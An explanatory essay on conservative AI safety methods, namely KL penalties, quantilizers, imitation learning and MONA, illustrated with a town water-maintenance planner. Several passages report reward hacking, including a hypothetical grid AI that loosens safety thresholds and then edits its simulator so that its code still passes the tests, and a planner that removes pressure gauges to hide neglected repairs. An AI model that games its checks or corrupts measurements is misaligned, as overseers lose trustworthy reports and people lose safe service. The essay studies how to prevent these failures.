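# Keeping AI plans close to what people would plan

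## Why plans are kept close to what people would do

Several AI safety methods keep an AI's plans close to those that people already make or understand. These methods apply to systems that search many possible plans for one that scores well according to a person or a model of a person's judgement. Such a search can find plans nobody would have thought of. This is much of its value, but it is also a risk, because a person may be unable to tell an excellent unfamiliar plan from a harmful one that looks excellent. Conservative methods give up part of the search so that a person can judge the plans it produces.

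### A town plans its water maintenance

Suppose a town cuts its yearly budget for water maintenance from $10 million to $8 million and asks an AI how to spend the $8 million. The AI writes many detailed plans, each with a one-page summary that gives the cost, the length of new pipe, the expected hours without water over the year, and the expected number of complaints. An official reads the summaries and rates the plans from 0 to 100. The town carries out the plan with the highest rating.

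The summary has no line for shut-off valves. Crews need to open and close these regularly, because a valve that sits untouched for years can seize. If a main then bursts, the crew has to cut off water to a whole district instead of one street. Valve work costs money and improves none of the four figures this year. A plan that drops it can spend the savings on new pipe, so it looks slightly better than an otherwise identical plan that keeps it.

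Suppose that one in a hundred of the plans the AI might write leaves out the valve work, and that these plans always get the highest ratings. A town that picked one plan at random would have a 1% chance of getting one without the valve work. If it picks the best-rated of n plans, the chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten plans, 63% for a hundred and more than 99% for five hundred. The larger search alone raises the risk, since the official judges exactly as before and nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

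The official's rating is a proxy reward, a score that designers use because they cannot write down in full what they want. A proxy reward can be wrong without doing damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, in which the official overrates every plan by ten points and the best-rated plan is still the best plan. Errors do damage only when they differ between plans and favour the ones the search prefers.

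A tight budget tends to produce errors of that kind. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that improves the world with limited resources, where people value several attributes of the world but the robot's objective mentions only some. They prove that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any valve work remained, the robot could still score higher by moving that money to new pipe, so the process would not have settled. This need not leave people worse off overall. A net loss is certain only under further conditions, including that the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

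*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

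Random error in the ratings also inflates the winner's rating. If sixteen plans are equally good and the official's errors are independent and bell-shaped, the best-rated plan will be overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite when it scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. More careful measurement therefore removes much of the inflation caused by random error. It doesn't help with the valves, because an official who reads the same one-page summary sixteen times still learns nothing about them.

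### Why familiar plans are easier to judge

The same official, with the same summary, may have judged the engineers' own plans fairly accurately for twenty years. This is partly because the official has seen how such plans turn out. It is also because the engineers look after the valves from habit and professional duty, whether or not anyone asks, so good figures have usually come with sound valve work. The four figures are a fair guide to the whole plan as long as people like that write the plans. A search that keeps whatever scores best can pick a plan with good figures and poor valve work.

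*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in training language models. Any evaluator reduces what people want to a simpler score, and very different behaviours can get the same score. Early in training, higher scores go with better work. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

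*MONA*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about a training method from Google DeepMind, compares people's ability to evaluate an AI's actions to a spotlight in the night. People know how to evaluate what the AI does inside the lit area, but once it leaves they can only guess. One response is to widen the spotlight. This is the aim of scalable oversight, which is research on helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. The town could give its official a longer summary, an independent engineer, or a second AI that looks for omissions. The other response is to train the planner so that it has no incentive to leave the lit area. The two can be used together, but only the second offers protection when the official has no idea which harms to look for.

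A plan can be good even if it is unfamiliar. *MONA* (2025) by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, the paper behind the post, gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward because the rules settle who has won, but the water plan does not. If the AI proposes something that baffles the engineers and still scores 98, it may have found what they missed for decades, or it may have exploited a flaw in the summary. The official may not be able to tell which.

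### Measuring closeness

To say how close a planner is to familiar plans, researchers treat both the planner and the people as policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or plan in each situation. The trusted policy is the behaviour of the people whose plans count as acceptable, here the town's engineers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask only that the trusted people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Nobody knows the engineers' exact probabilities, so developers keep the planner close to an approximation called the base policy. This is usually a model that has learned from examples to predict what such people would write.

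The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy and a base policy it is

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · ln( new(x) / base(x) ),

where the sum runs over all plans x. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. One way to read it is as the average amount of evidence that a single plan gives an observer that it came from the new policy and not from the base policy.

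With only two kinds of plan the formula becomes easy to work. Let b be the probability that the base policy drops the valve work, and p the probability that the new policy does. Then

KL = p · ln(p / b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − b)).

| Base policy drops valve work | New policy drops valve work | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 63% | 2.3 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
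| never | any positive probability | infinite |

The last two rows show why the measure is attractive. Moving probability onto something the base policy almost never does incurs a large penalty, and moving it onto something the base policy never does is forbidden. The first row shows a weakness, because doubling the frequency of a harm already in the base policy adds almost no penalty.

The divergence between two policies also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose the engineers never drop the valve work but the base policy, an imperfect copy of them, does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the engineers to the copy is only 0.01 nats, but the divergence from the copy to the engineers is infinite. Cohen and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate people can be expected to make only the first divergence small. A planner may therefore stay very close to its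 base policy and still do things the trusted people would never do.

Researchers also use KL divergence to track how strongly a system has been optimized for its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned proxy reward and checked the results with a separate "gold" scorer that stood in for the truth. They could predict the gold score from the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies, and they found that too much optimization eventually lowered the gold score.

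### Cheating in one step or in several

Reward hacking is getting a high reward for behaviour that the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, from multi-step reward hacking, in which the policy follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the high reward.

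The plan that drops the valve work and collects its rating at once is a single-step hack. A multi-step hack could occur if the AI ran the programme through the year and received a final score based on cost and recorded water pressure. In January it proposes replacing forty old pressure gauges across the town with ten new ones near the centre, which is a plausible way to save money. In July it stops repairing leaks in the outlying districts. The old gauges would have recorded the falling pressure there, and replacing them would have saved very little if the repairs had continued. Together, the two decisions produce an excellent score but leave taps on the edge of town dry. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general danger that a planner that selects for good-looking predicted outcomes may corrupt a measurement when doing so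 is easier than achieving the goal.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step reward hacking more dangerous than the single-step kind, because a single action leaves fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and because early steps can lead to situations no person has experienced. This judgement is about typical cases, since a single action as large as a complete ten-year plan can hide a great deal. The argument therefore depends on designers choosing steps small enough for a person to assess.

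### The proposals and what divides them

One conservative proposal limits how far a planner may move from its base policy, commonly by reducing its reward as its KL divergence from that policy grows. Developers already do this when they train language models by reinforcement learning. A related design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans drawn from a base policy. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a response to objectives that leave out things people care about.

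Imitation learning drops the score altogether. The system learns to predict what a human planner would do and then does it, so the town gets roughly the plan its engineers would have written, but faster.

The third proposal keeps the search for high reward but changes where the reward comes from. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano described an agent that takes whichever action the person judging it (its overseer) would rate highest after considering it at length. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) turns this into a training method. It rewards each step for how useful a foresighted overseer expects it to be, and later outcomes don't affect that reward. In the town's case, the pressure readings in December would not affect the AI's reward for what it did in January.

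The view opposed to all three is that AI systems should learn from the actual results of their actions, while people watch for failures and correct the reward when they find one. This view is appealing because an outcome can be worth rewarding even when nobody knows how to reach it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a cure for cancer, but they also argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed outcome objective tends towards catastrophe, because designers cannot list every failure in advance.

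The first dispute is over whether staying close to what people would do keeps harm unlikely. Cohen and colleagues grant that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy, but this depends heavily on how tight the limit is. By the two-outcome formula, a limit of 1 nat lets the probability of a one-in-a-million plan rise to about 9.5%. Picking the best of a hundred plans moves a policy by at most 3.6 nats, according to a bound that Wahi cites. In the water example, picking this way raised the risk from 1% to 63%. Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly that this "distance" has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

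People also disagree about whether a planner limited to familiar plans can still cause harm. Engineers facing a budget cut do sometimes put off valve work, and a planner that does only what engineers would do can still choose the worst of those actions, or combine steps that each look routine into a harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method has a similar weakness, since each step toward a disastrous multi-step hack might also be the one that seems best to people.

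The remaining dispute is over the useful performance a planner loses by staying close to what people know. AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to reach with MONA, because everyone in a position to approve the move was surprised that it was good. A constrained planner can still be worth having. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the right degree of constraint gives better results than the designers had before they used any AI. How much performance a town or a laboratory should give up depends on how bad the hidden failures could be. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for the strongly superhuman systems they expected later, but did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

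## Limiting how far a planner may move from a trusted policy

The engineers in the water example have seldom written a plan that led to disaster. Limiting how far the planner may move from their habits therefore restrains every harm the engineers rarely cause, including harms nobody has thought of. The protection is relative to the base policy, so if a learned copy of the engineers gives a harmful plan more probability than they would, the limit lets the planner give it more probability too.

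### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer takes a base policy, a score and a fraction q. It ranks the plans the base policy could produce by score and keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it copies the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan the base policy could produce.

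The bound on harm follows in two steps. The plans that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q under the base policy and must now have a total of 1, so each one's base probability is divided by q. Every other plan gets zero, except that a plan straddling the cut-off gets something in between. For every plan x, therefore,

quantilizer(x) ≤ base(x) / q.

Now let harm(x) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all plans gives

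Σ quantilizer(x) · harm(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ base(x) · harm(x).

When a planner picks from the best fraction q of a base policy's plans, expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base policy would cause. Picking from the best 10% can multiply expected harm by up to 10, and picking from the best 1% by up to 100. The derivation doesn't use the score that ranks the plans, so the bound holds however inaccurate the score is. It also holds for all possible harms at once.

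Suppose the engineers would propose shutting down the town's only reserve well once in 100,000 plans, and the official would rate this plan 100. A planner that searched for the highest rating would choose it every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 1,000 times.

The same quantilizer would not prevent the valves from being neglected, because the 1% of plans that drop the valve work are also the best-rated 1%. The risk would reach its upper bound of 100 times 1%, or 100%. With q = 0.1 it would be 10%. Quantilizing can multiply the base policy's risk by up to 1/q, so it protects people only if the base policy does the harm much less often than q.

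Taylor also proved that no planner with the same guarantee against harm gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose designers require expected harm to stay within 100 times the base policy's, whatever the harm turns out to be. Because all the harm could come from a single plan, no plan's probability may rise more than 100-fold. The planner then gets the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring plans 100-fold until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. A reply to *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, calls this theorem the important part of the work because developers now routinely keep language models close to a safe policy by other means.

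The reply also describes a procedure in which developers train a model to imitate people, draw many samples from it, score them to estimate the cut-off, and keep drawing until a sample clears it. At q = 0.01 this takes about a hundred draws for each plan. Taking the best of a hundred draws is almost as good and obeys the same cap, because a plan must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing it in a hundred tries is at most a hundred times its base probability. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, however, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

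Any planner that settles for "good enough" might build a second AI that maximizes the score, since maximizing is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI points out that the cap covers this case too. If the engineers almost never hand the town's decisions to an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer based on their plans will rarely do so either.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when a quantilizer is better than copying people or maximizing the score. Carey splits the true value of a plan into its score and a remainder that the score leaves out. The designers do not know the remainder, but they assume that it lowers the value of people's own plans by at most k on average. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention something must at least demonstrate it.

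If the remainder can only make a plan worse, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the official's ratings and the hidden harm are both measured in points. The engineers' plans have an average rating of 50, the best tenth average 80, and the best hundredth average 90.

| How the town picks a plan | Average rating | Guaranteed value if k = 1 | Guaranteed value if k = 5 |
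|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the engineers (q = 1) | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| Best tenth (q = 0.1) | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Best hundredth (q = 0.01) | 90 | −10 | −410 |

When the engineers' plans contain one point of hidden harm on average, picking from the best tenth gives the highest guarantee, but when they contain five, the town does better to copy the engineers. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the hidden harm is in the highest-rated plans. The actual result could be much better, but the town can't count on that if it doesn't know where the harm is.

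Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of the engineers' plans have an unrecorded benefit of 1,000 points and the other half have an unrecorded harm of 1,000. These average to zero, so the engineers' record looks harmless, but a quantilizer could happen to keep only the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can reach c points, the guaranteed value falls by another c(1 − q)/q, which is nine times c at q = 0.1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, either imitating or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

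A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks where people's plans seldom do hidden harm, the score leaves out few large benefits, and the best-rated plans are enough of an improvement to justify the added risk. This may be true of routine maintenance planning, but not of decisions that often have enormous good or bad effects the score leaves out.

Carey also ran small experiments on three simulated tasks in which the given score differed from true performance. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but its score rewarded it for being far to the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed it by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the valley and in a pinball game. Pinball was the only task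 that met the condition for the guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded attempts and only approximated the ideal, so the results are better evidence of how hard a quantilizer is to build than of whether the theorem holds.

### Penalizing divergence

The KL penalty that developers use for language models is a softer limit. The objective is to find the new policy that maximizes

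(average reward under new) − β · KL(new ‖ base),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers do not always include the penalty explicitly. Training starts from the base policy and usually stops long before it converges, so the model tends to stay close anyway.

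The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

best(x) = base(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where R(x) is the reward for plan x and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(x) = β · ln(best(x)/base(x)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the base policy cancel, and what remains is

β · ln Z − β · KL(new ‖ best).

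The first term does not depend on the new policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the new policy equals the best one, which is therefore the unique optimum.

Under this formula, a plan with base probability zero keeps probability zero, because multiplying zero by any finite number leaves zero. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the main safety advantage of KL divergence. If the engineers would never poison the reservoir, and the base policy gives that plan probability zero, no rating can make the planner do it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also observe that two plans with the same reward keep the relative probability they had under the base policy. If a familiar plan and a bizarre one both get a rating of 95, the planner still favours the familiar one by as much as the engineers would.

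When the ratings differ, the penalty weight determines how much protection remains. For example, shutting down the reserve well could have a base probability of 1 in 100,000 but a rating 8 points higher than every other plan.

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | about 1 in 13,500 |
| 1 | about 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | about 8.9 million | 98.9% |

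*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, with one good output and many rare bad ones that an automated judge overrates. The bad outputs together become more likely than the good one once the judge's error, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the initial odds against them. In the example, this happens when β falls below about 0.7, so reducing β from 4 to 0.5 turns a bad output from a negligible risk into a near certainty.

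They also measured the effect on a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. The original model gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and the optimal policy for that judge was wrong 37.7% of the time at a fixed weight on the divergence penalty. Correcting the judge helped only if the corrections covered the rare wrong answers. When they replaced the judge's scores with true ones for 256 answers drawn from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because almost all of those answers were already right. When they instead drew 256 answers from a distribution weighted towards those an optimized model might give, the error rate fell to 2.1%. A limit on divergence therefore works better if people also check the plans that the planner is likely to move towards.

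A penalty can match the quantilizer's cap if the ratings have a fixed range. With ratings from 0 to 100 and a penalty of weight β, no plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(100/β), so a β of about 22 keeps every increase below 100-fold. At that weight, however, rating a plan 8 points higher raises its odds by a factor of only about 1.4, and the search loses much of its value.

### What each measure of distance allows

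The quantilizer limits the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. KL divergence limits the average logarithm of that ratio, which is a weaker restriction. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 the ratio is never above 100, so its divergence from the base policy is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The reverse does not hold. A planner with a bare budget of 4.6 nats may raise the probability of a one-in-100,000 plan to about 46%:

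0.46 · ln(0.46/0.00001) + 0.54 · ln(0.54/0.99999) ≈ 4.94 − 0.33 ≈ 4.6.

The probability of the harmful plan has risen 46,000-fold, but the natural logarithm of that factor is only 10.7. The planner chooses the harmful plan in 46% of cases and behaves like the base policy in the rest, so the average stays within the limit of 4.6 nats. If the harmful plan were rated higher than every other plan, a planner maximizing its rating within that limit would raise the harmful plan's probability to 46%.

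Two other measures are useful for comparison. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of plans. Chi-squared divergence is the average under the new policy of the ratio itself, minus 1. In the table, each limit is just wide enough to permit every quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| What designers limit | Limit | Highest probability allowed for a plan with base probability 1 in 100,000 |
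|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 3.1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 46% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

A tighter limit on total variation would lower the last figure but leave a deeper problem. Moving 1% of the probability onto a plan adds the same distance whether the engineers choose that plan every week or would never consider it. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a planner maximizes reward under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the reward. If some other action had gained probability, the planner could move a little of that gain to an optimal action and raise the reward without increasing the distance, so its policy would not have been the best one available. This holds even when the base policy is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. Designers impose limits because they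 fear what a reward-maximizing planner would do, but under this limit all the added probability goes to the actions such a planner would choose.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the case for chi-squared divergence. As a plan becomes less typical of the base policy, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. They also prove a guarantee about true performance. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

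true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared) ).

With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.7. With r = 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so the same figures don't guarantee any improvement. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on harm because it can show that the new policy is better than people's own. But designers need to know how well the proxy tracks a true reward that they cannot measure directly.

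In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with language models, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 by this measure, and optimizing without a limit reduced the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, so having some limit mattered far more than which of the two was used. For each method, they reported results for the penalty weight with the best true score, which designers normally couldn't see.

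### Why the limit must apply to whole plans

Suppose the planner makes ten decisions over the year and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.01. Each decision may become 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, so a sequence of ten may become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. If the engineers would make each decision in a sequence 1% of the time, they would follow the whole sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the planner could follow it every time. If the planner instead quantilized complete ten-step plans, it would follow that sequence with probability at most 10⁻¹⁸.

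Limiting each decision separately gives that protection only if the ten factors multiply to no more than 100. If the factors are equal, each can be at most 1.58, so the planner must choose from the best 63% of options at every step.

Quantilizing each step separately is safe if the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each step. Overpaying for pipe in March does not make overpaying in June any worse, so if each month's expected loss rises at most 100-fold, the year's expected loss also rises at most 100-fold. But in the multi-step reward hack with the pressure gauges, almost all the harm comes from combining two decisions, which limiting each step separately does not prevent.

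Small changes can also add up without such a scheme. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated controller that gives insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked close to it, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore limited how much the controller could change the distribution of situations it reached and actions it took in them. The base policy scored −72.6, where higher is better, and a controller with no limit scored −599. The best limit on individual actions gave −73.4, no improvement on the base policy, while a chi-squared limit on situations and actions gave −47.6. The difference was much smaller in a traffic simulation, where the usual KL limit on actions gave −1.33 and the limit on situations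 and actions gave −1.15.

Vanessa Kosoy (2018 posts listed in the LessWrong index) extended quantilizers in a similar way. In her version, the hidden harm depends on the situations the planner passes through and adds up over time. The limit caps how many times more often the planner may reach any situation than the base policy would. She showed that a computer can efficiently find the best policy within this limit when the possible situations and their probabilities are known. The pressure-gauge scheme fits this framework only if the description of a situation includes which gauges are still in place.

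KL divergence also adds up over steps, so an allowance that looks small for one step can become large. An average of 0.1 nats per step comes to 10 nats over a hundred steps. Cohen and colleagues point out that a planner can save its allowance by following the base policy for a long time. If it then uses all ten nats at once, it can take with certainty an action that the base policy would take about once in 22,000 times. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per step. Their own definition covers all the planner's remaining actions under the least favourable observations it could receive. With a fixed total, a planner that runs for ten years has on average a tenth as much divergence to use each year as one that runs for one year.

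## Imitating human planners

An AI that imitates human planners doesn't pursue a score, so it has none to exploit. When the town's AI imitates the town's engineers, the official's rating doesn't affect the plan, so the missing line about valves can't bias the AI towards plans without valve work. The AI still makes the engineers' mistakes, about as often as they do.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation probably would not lead to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then let everyone die. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and better training makes imitations better. The imitator would first have to gain total control, which no person it learned from has managed to do. This is a reply to the objection that nobody knows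 what people would do with such control, since nobody has had it. The argument does not rule out ordinary harms such as seized valves, which people do cause. It also assumes that training brings the imitator close to the person in the sense that matters for safety.

### What training by prediction guarantees

Developers train an imitator on records of what people did. For each recorded action x, the training penalty is −ln imitator(x), which is small if the imitator gave x a high probability. Over many records, the average penalty approaches

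−Σ trusted(x) · ln imitator(x) = −Σ trusted(x) · ln trusted(x) + KL(trusted ‖ imitator).

The first term on the right depends only on the people, so training can reduce the penalty only by reducing KL(trusted ‖ imitator). If the engineers do something once in a thousand plans and the imitator gives it probability zero, the average penalty is infinite, but putting a little probability on things the engineers would never do adds almost nothing to it. A good predictor therefore gives a little probability to almost everything.

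Records also can't show that people would never do something. Suppose the engineers have written 1,000 plans, none of which shuts down the reserve well. A predictor that initially treated every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally plausible would now give the next plan a 1 in 1,002 chance of shutting it down. Even if the engineers would never do this, an imitator that samples from these predictions will do it about once in a thousand plans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is greatest in new situations, where past behaviour rules out the least. A pure imitator would take such actions only occasionally and by chance, but a reward-seeking planner built on it could seek them out.

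Mistakes can also compound. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews a bound by Ross and Bagnell for an imitator that errs with probability ε per decision in the situations people normally reach. Over T decisions, it may make up to T²ε mistakes on average, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation in which it errs at every later step. With an error rate of 0.1% and twelve monthly decisions, the bound is 0.14 mistakes a year, compared with 0.012 if mistakes did not compound. Better training reduces the bound to about Tε where the imitator can recover from its mistakes. However, the earlier guarantees all assume a task that starts afresh, whereas the town has only one water system and cannot start again with a new one after a serious mistake.

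### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for tasks that never restart. It learns while it works, and it leaves a decision to the demonstrator (the person it imitates) when plausible models of that person disagree. It works in five steps:

1. Start with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives the probability of every action after any history, and each has a starting weight. The weights add up to 1.
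2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
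5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the town's imitator has three models of an engineer who must decide about this month's valve work.

| | Weight | Do all of it | Postpone some | Drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 25% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model C | 5% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
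| Weighted average | | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Lowest of the three | | 50% | 10% | 0% |

With α = 0.01, the imitator keeps all three models. It does all the work with probability 50%, postpones some with probability 10%, and asks the engineer with probability 40%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the models' weighted average and drop the valve work 2% of the time because of a model with only 5% of the weight.

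If the engineer chooses to do all the work the first four times the imitator asks, model C's weight falls to 0.9% and the imitator discards it. The lowest probabilities from the remaining models are 70% for doing all the work and 20% for postponing some, so the imitator now asks only 10% of the time.

As long as the true model of the engineer is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the engineer would be, because it uses the lowest of several probabilities, one of which is the engineer's own. The chance that the imitator ever discards the true model is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. If the true model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the chance is at most 1%. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it keep more models and ask more questions.

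An action can still become slightly more common overall, because the engineer may also choose it when asked. If model A is correct, the town does all the valve work with probability 50% + 40% × 80% = 82%, compared with 80% for the engineer alone. These differences can add up, so the guarantee for a whole history is weaker. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, and impossible events remain impossible.

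The authors also prove that the cubed probabilities of asking, added up over all decisions, have a finite expected total. The probability of asking must therefore tend to zero, although the questions need not stop. For example, if the probability at decision t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum. The imitator would have asked about 200 questions by the 10,000th decision and would be asking 1% of the time, but the number of questions would keep growing without limit.

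The bounds are very loose. With three possible actions and the weights above, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 7 × 10¹⁹. Over 1,000 decisions, the bound on a bad event is uninformative unless the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below about 1 in 10 to the power of 180 million. The imitator did far better than these bounds guarantee in a simulation where it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models, including the true one. In each run, about 12,300 decisions called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help with about 490 of them, or 4%. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

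Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest using this imitator as the base policy for a planner with a KL limit. Because the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, a planner within 5 nats of the imitator is also within 5 nats of the demonstrator. This isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. The planner must also be able to ask for help, because sometimes no action will satisfy the limit.

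### The search for a practical version

The guarantees hold only if the list includes the true model of the demonstrator, an assumption Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Designers must also estimate that model's starting weight to choose α.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the design, Paul Christiano questioned how many times the imitator would have to ask. For example, the imitator might have a thousand models, only one of them correct, and face a thousand decisions. At each decision, exactly one model disagrees with all the others. That model is usually wrong, but at one decision it is the correct one, and following the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it must ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to the number of models, and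 a realistic list of models would be astronomically long.

Cohen replied that this case is far-fetched, since ordinary observations should eliminate a large share of the models at once. The remaining models would be those that predict well until a mistake would do the most damage. Another participant sketched a rule that would limit the number of questions to roughly the ratio of the total weight of such models to the weight of the true one, plus a small term. Christiano accepted this for people whose choices are fully predictable, but thought the ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also worried that running many models instead of one could multiply the computation needed by the same ratio.

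In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the imitator. An obvious candidate is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models that stand in for the kept set. Some earlier experiments found that imitators were more robust when they deferred to a person whenever the models in an ensemble disagreed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues were reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, because a handful of models may all miss the possibility that matters.

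*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related algorithm that is efficient. It takes several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without specifying which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

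With s = 1 and a single attempt, each output gets the lowest probability that any model gives it, exactly as in the pessimistic imitator. With s = 2, the three models in the table would do all the valve work 60% of the time, postpone some of it 15% of the time, and give no answer 25% of the time. Developers can use this method on existing language models, but they need some other reason to believe that s of the models are safe.

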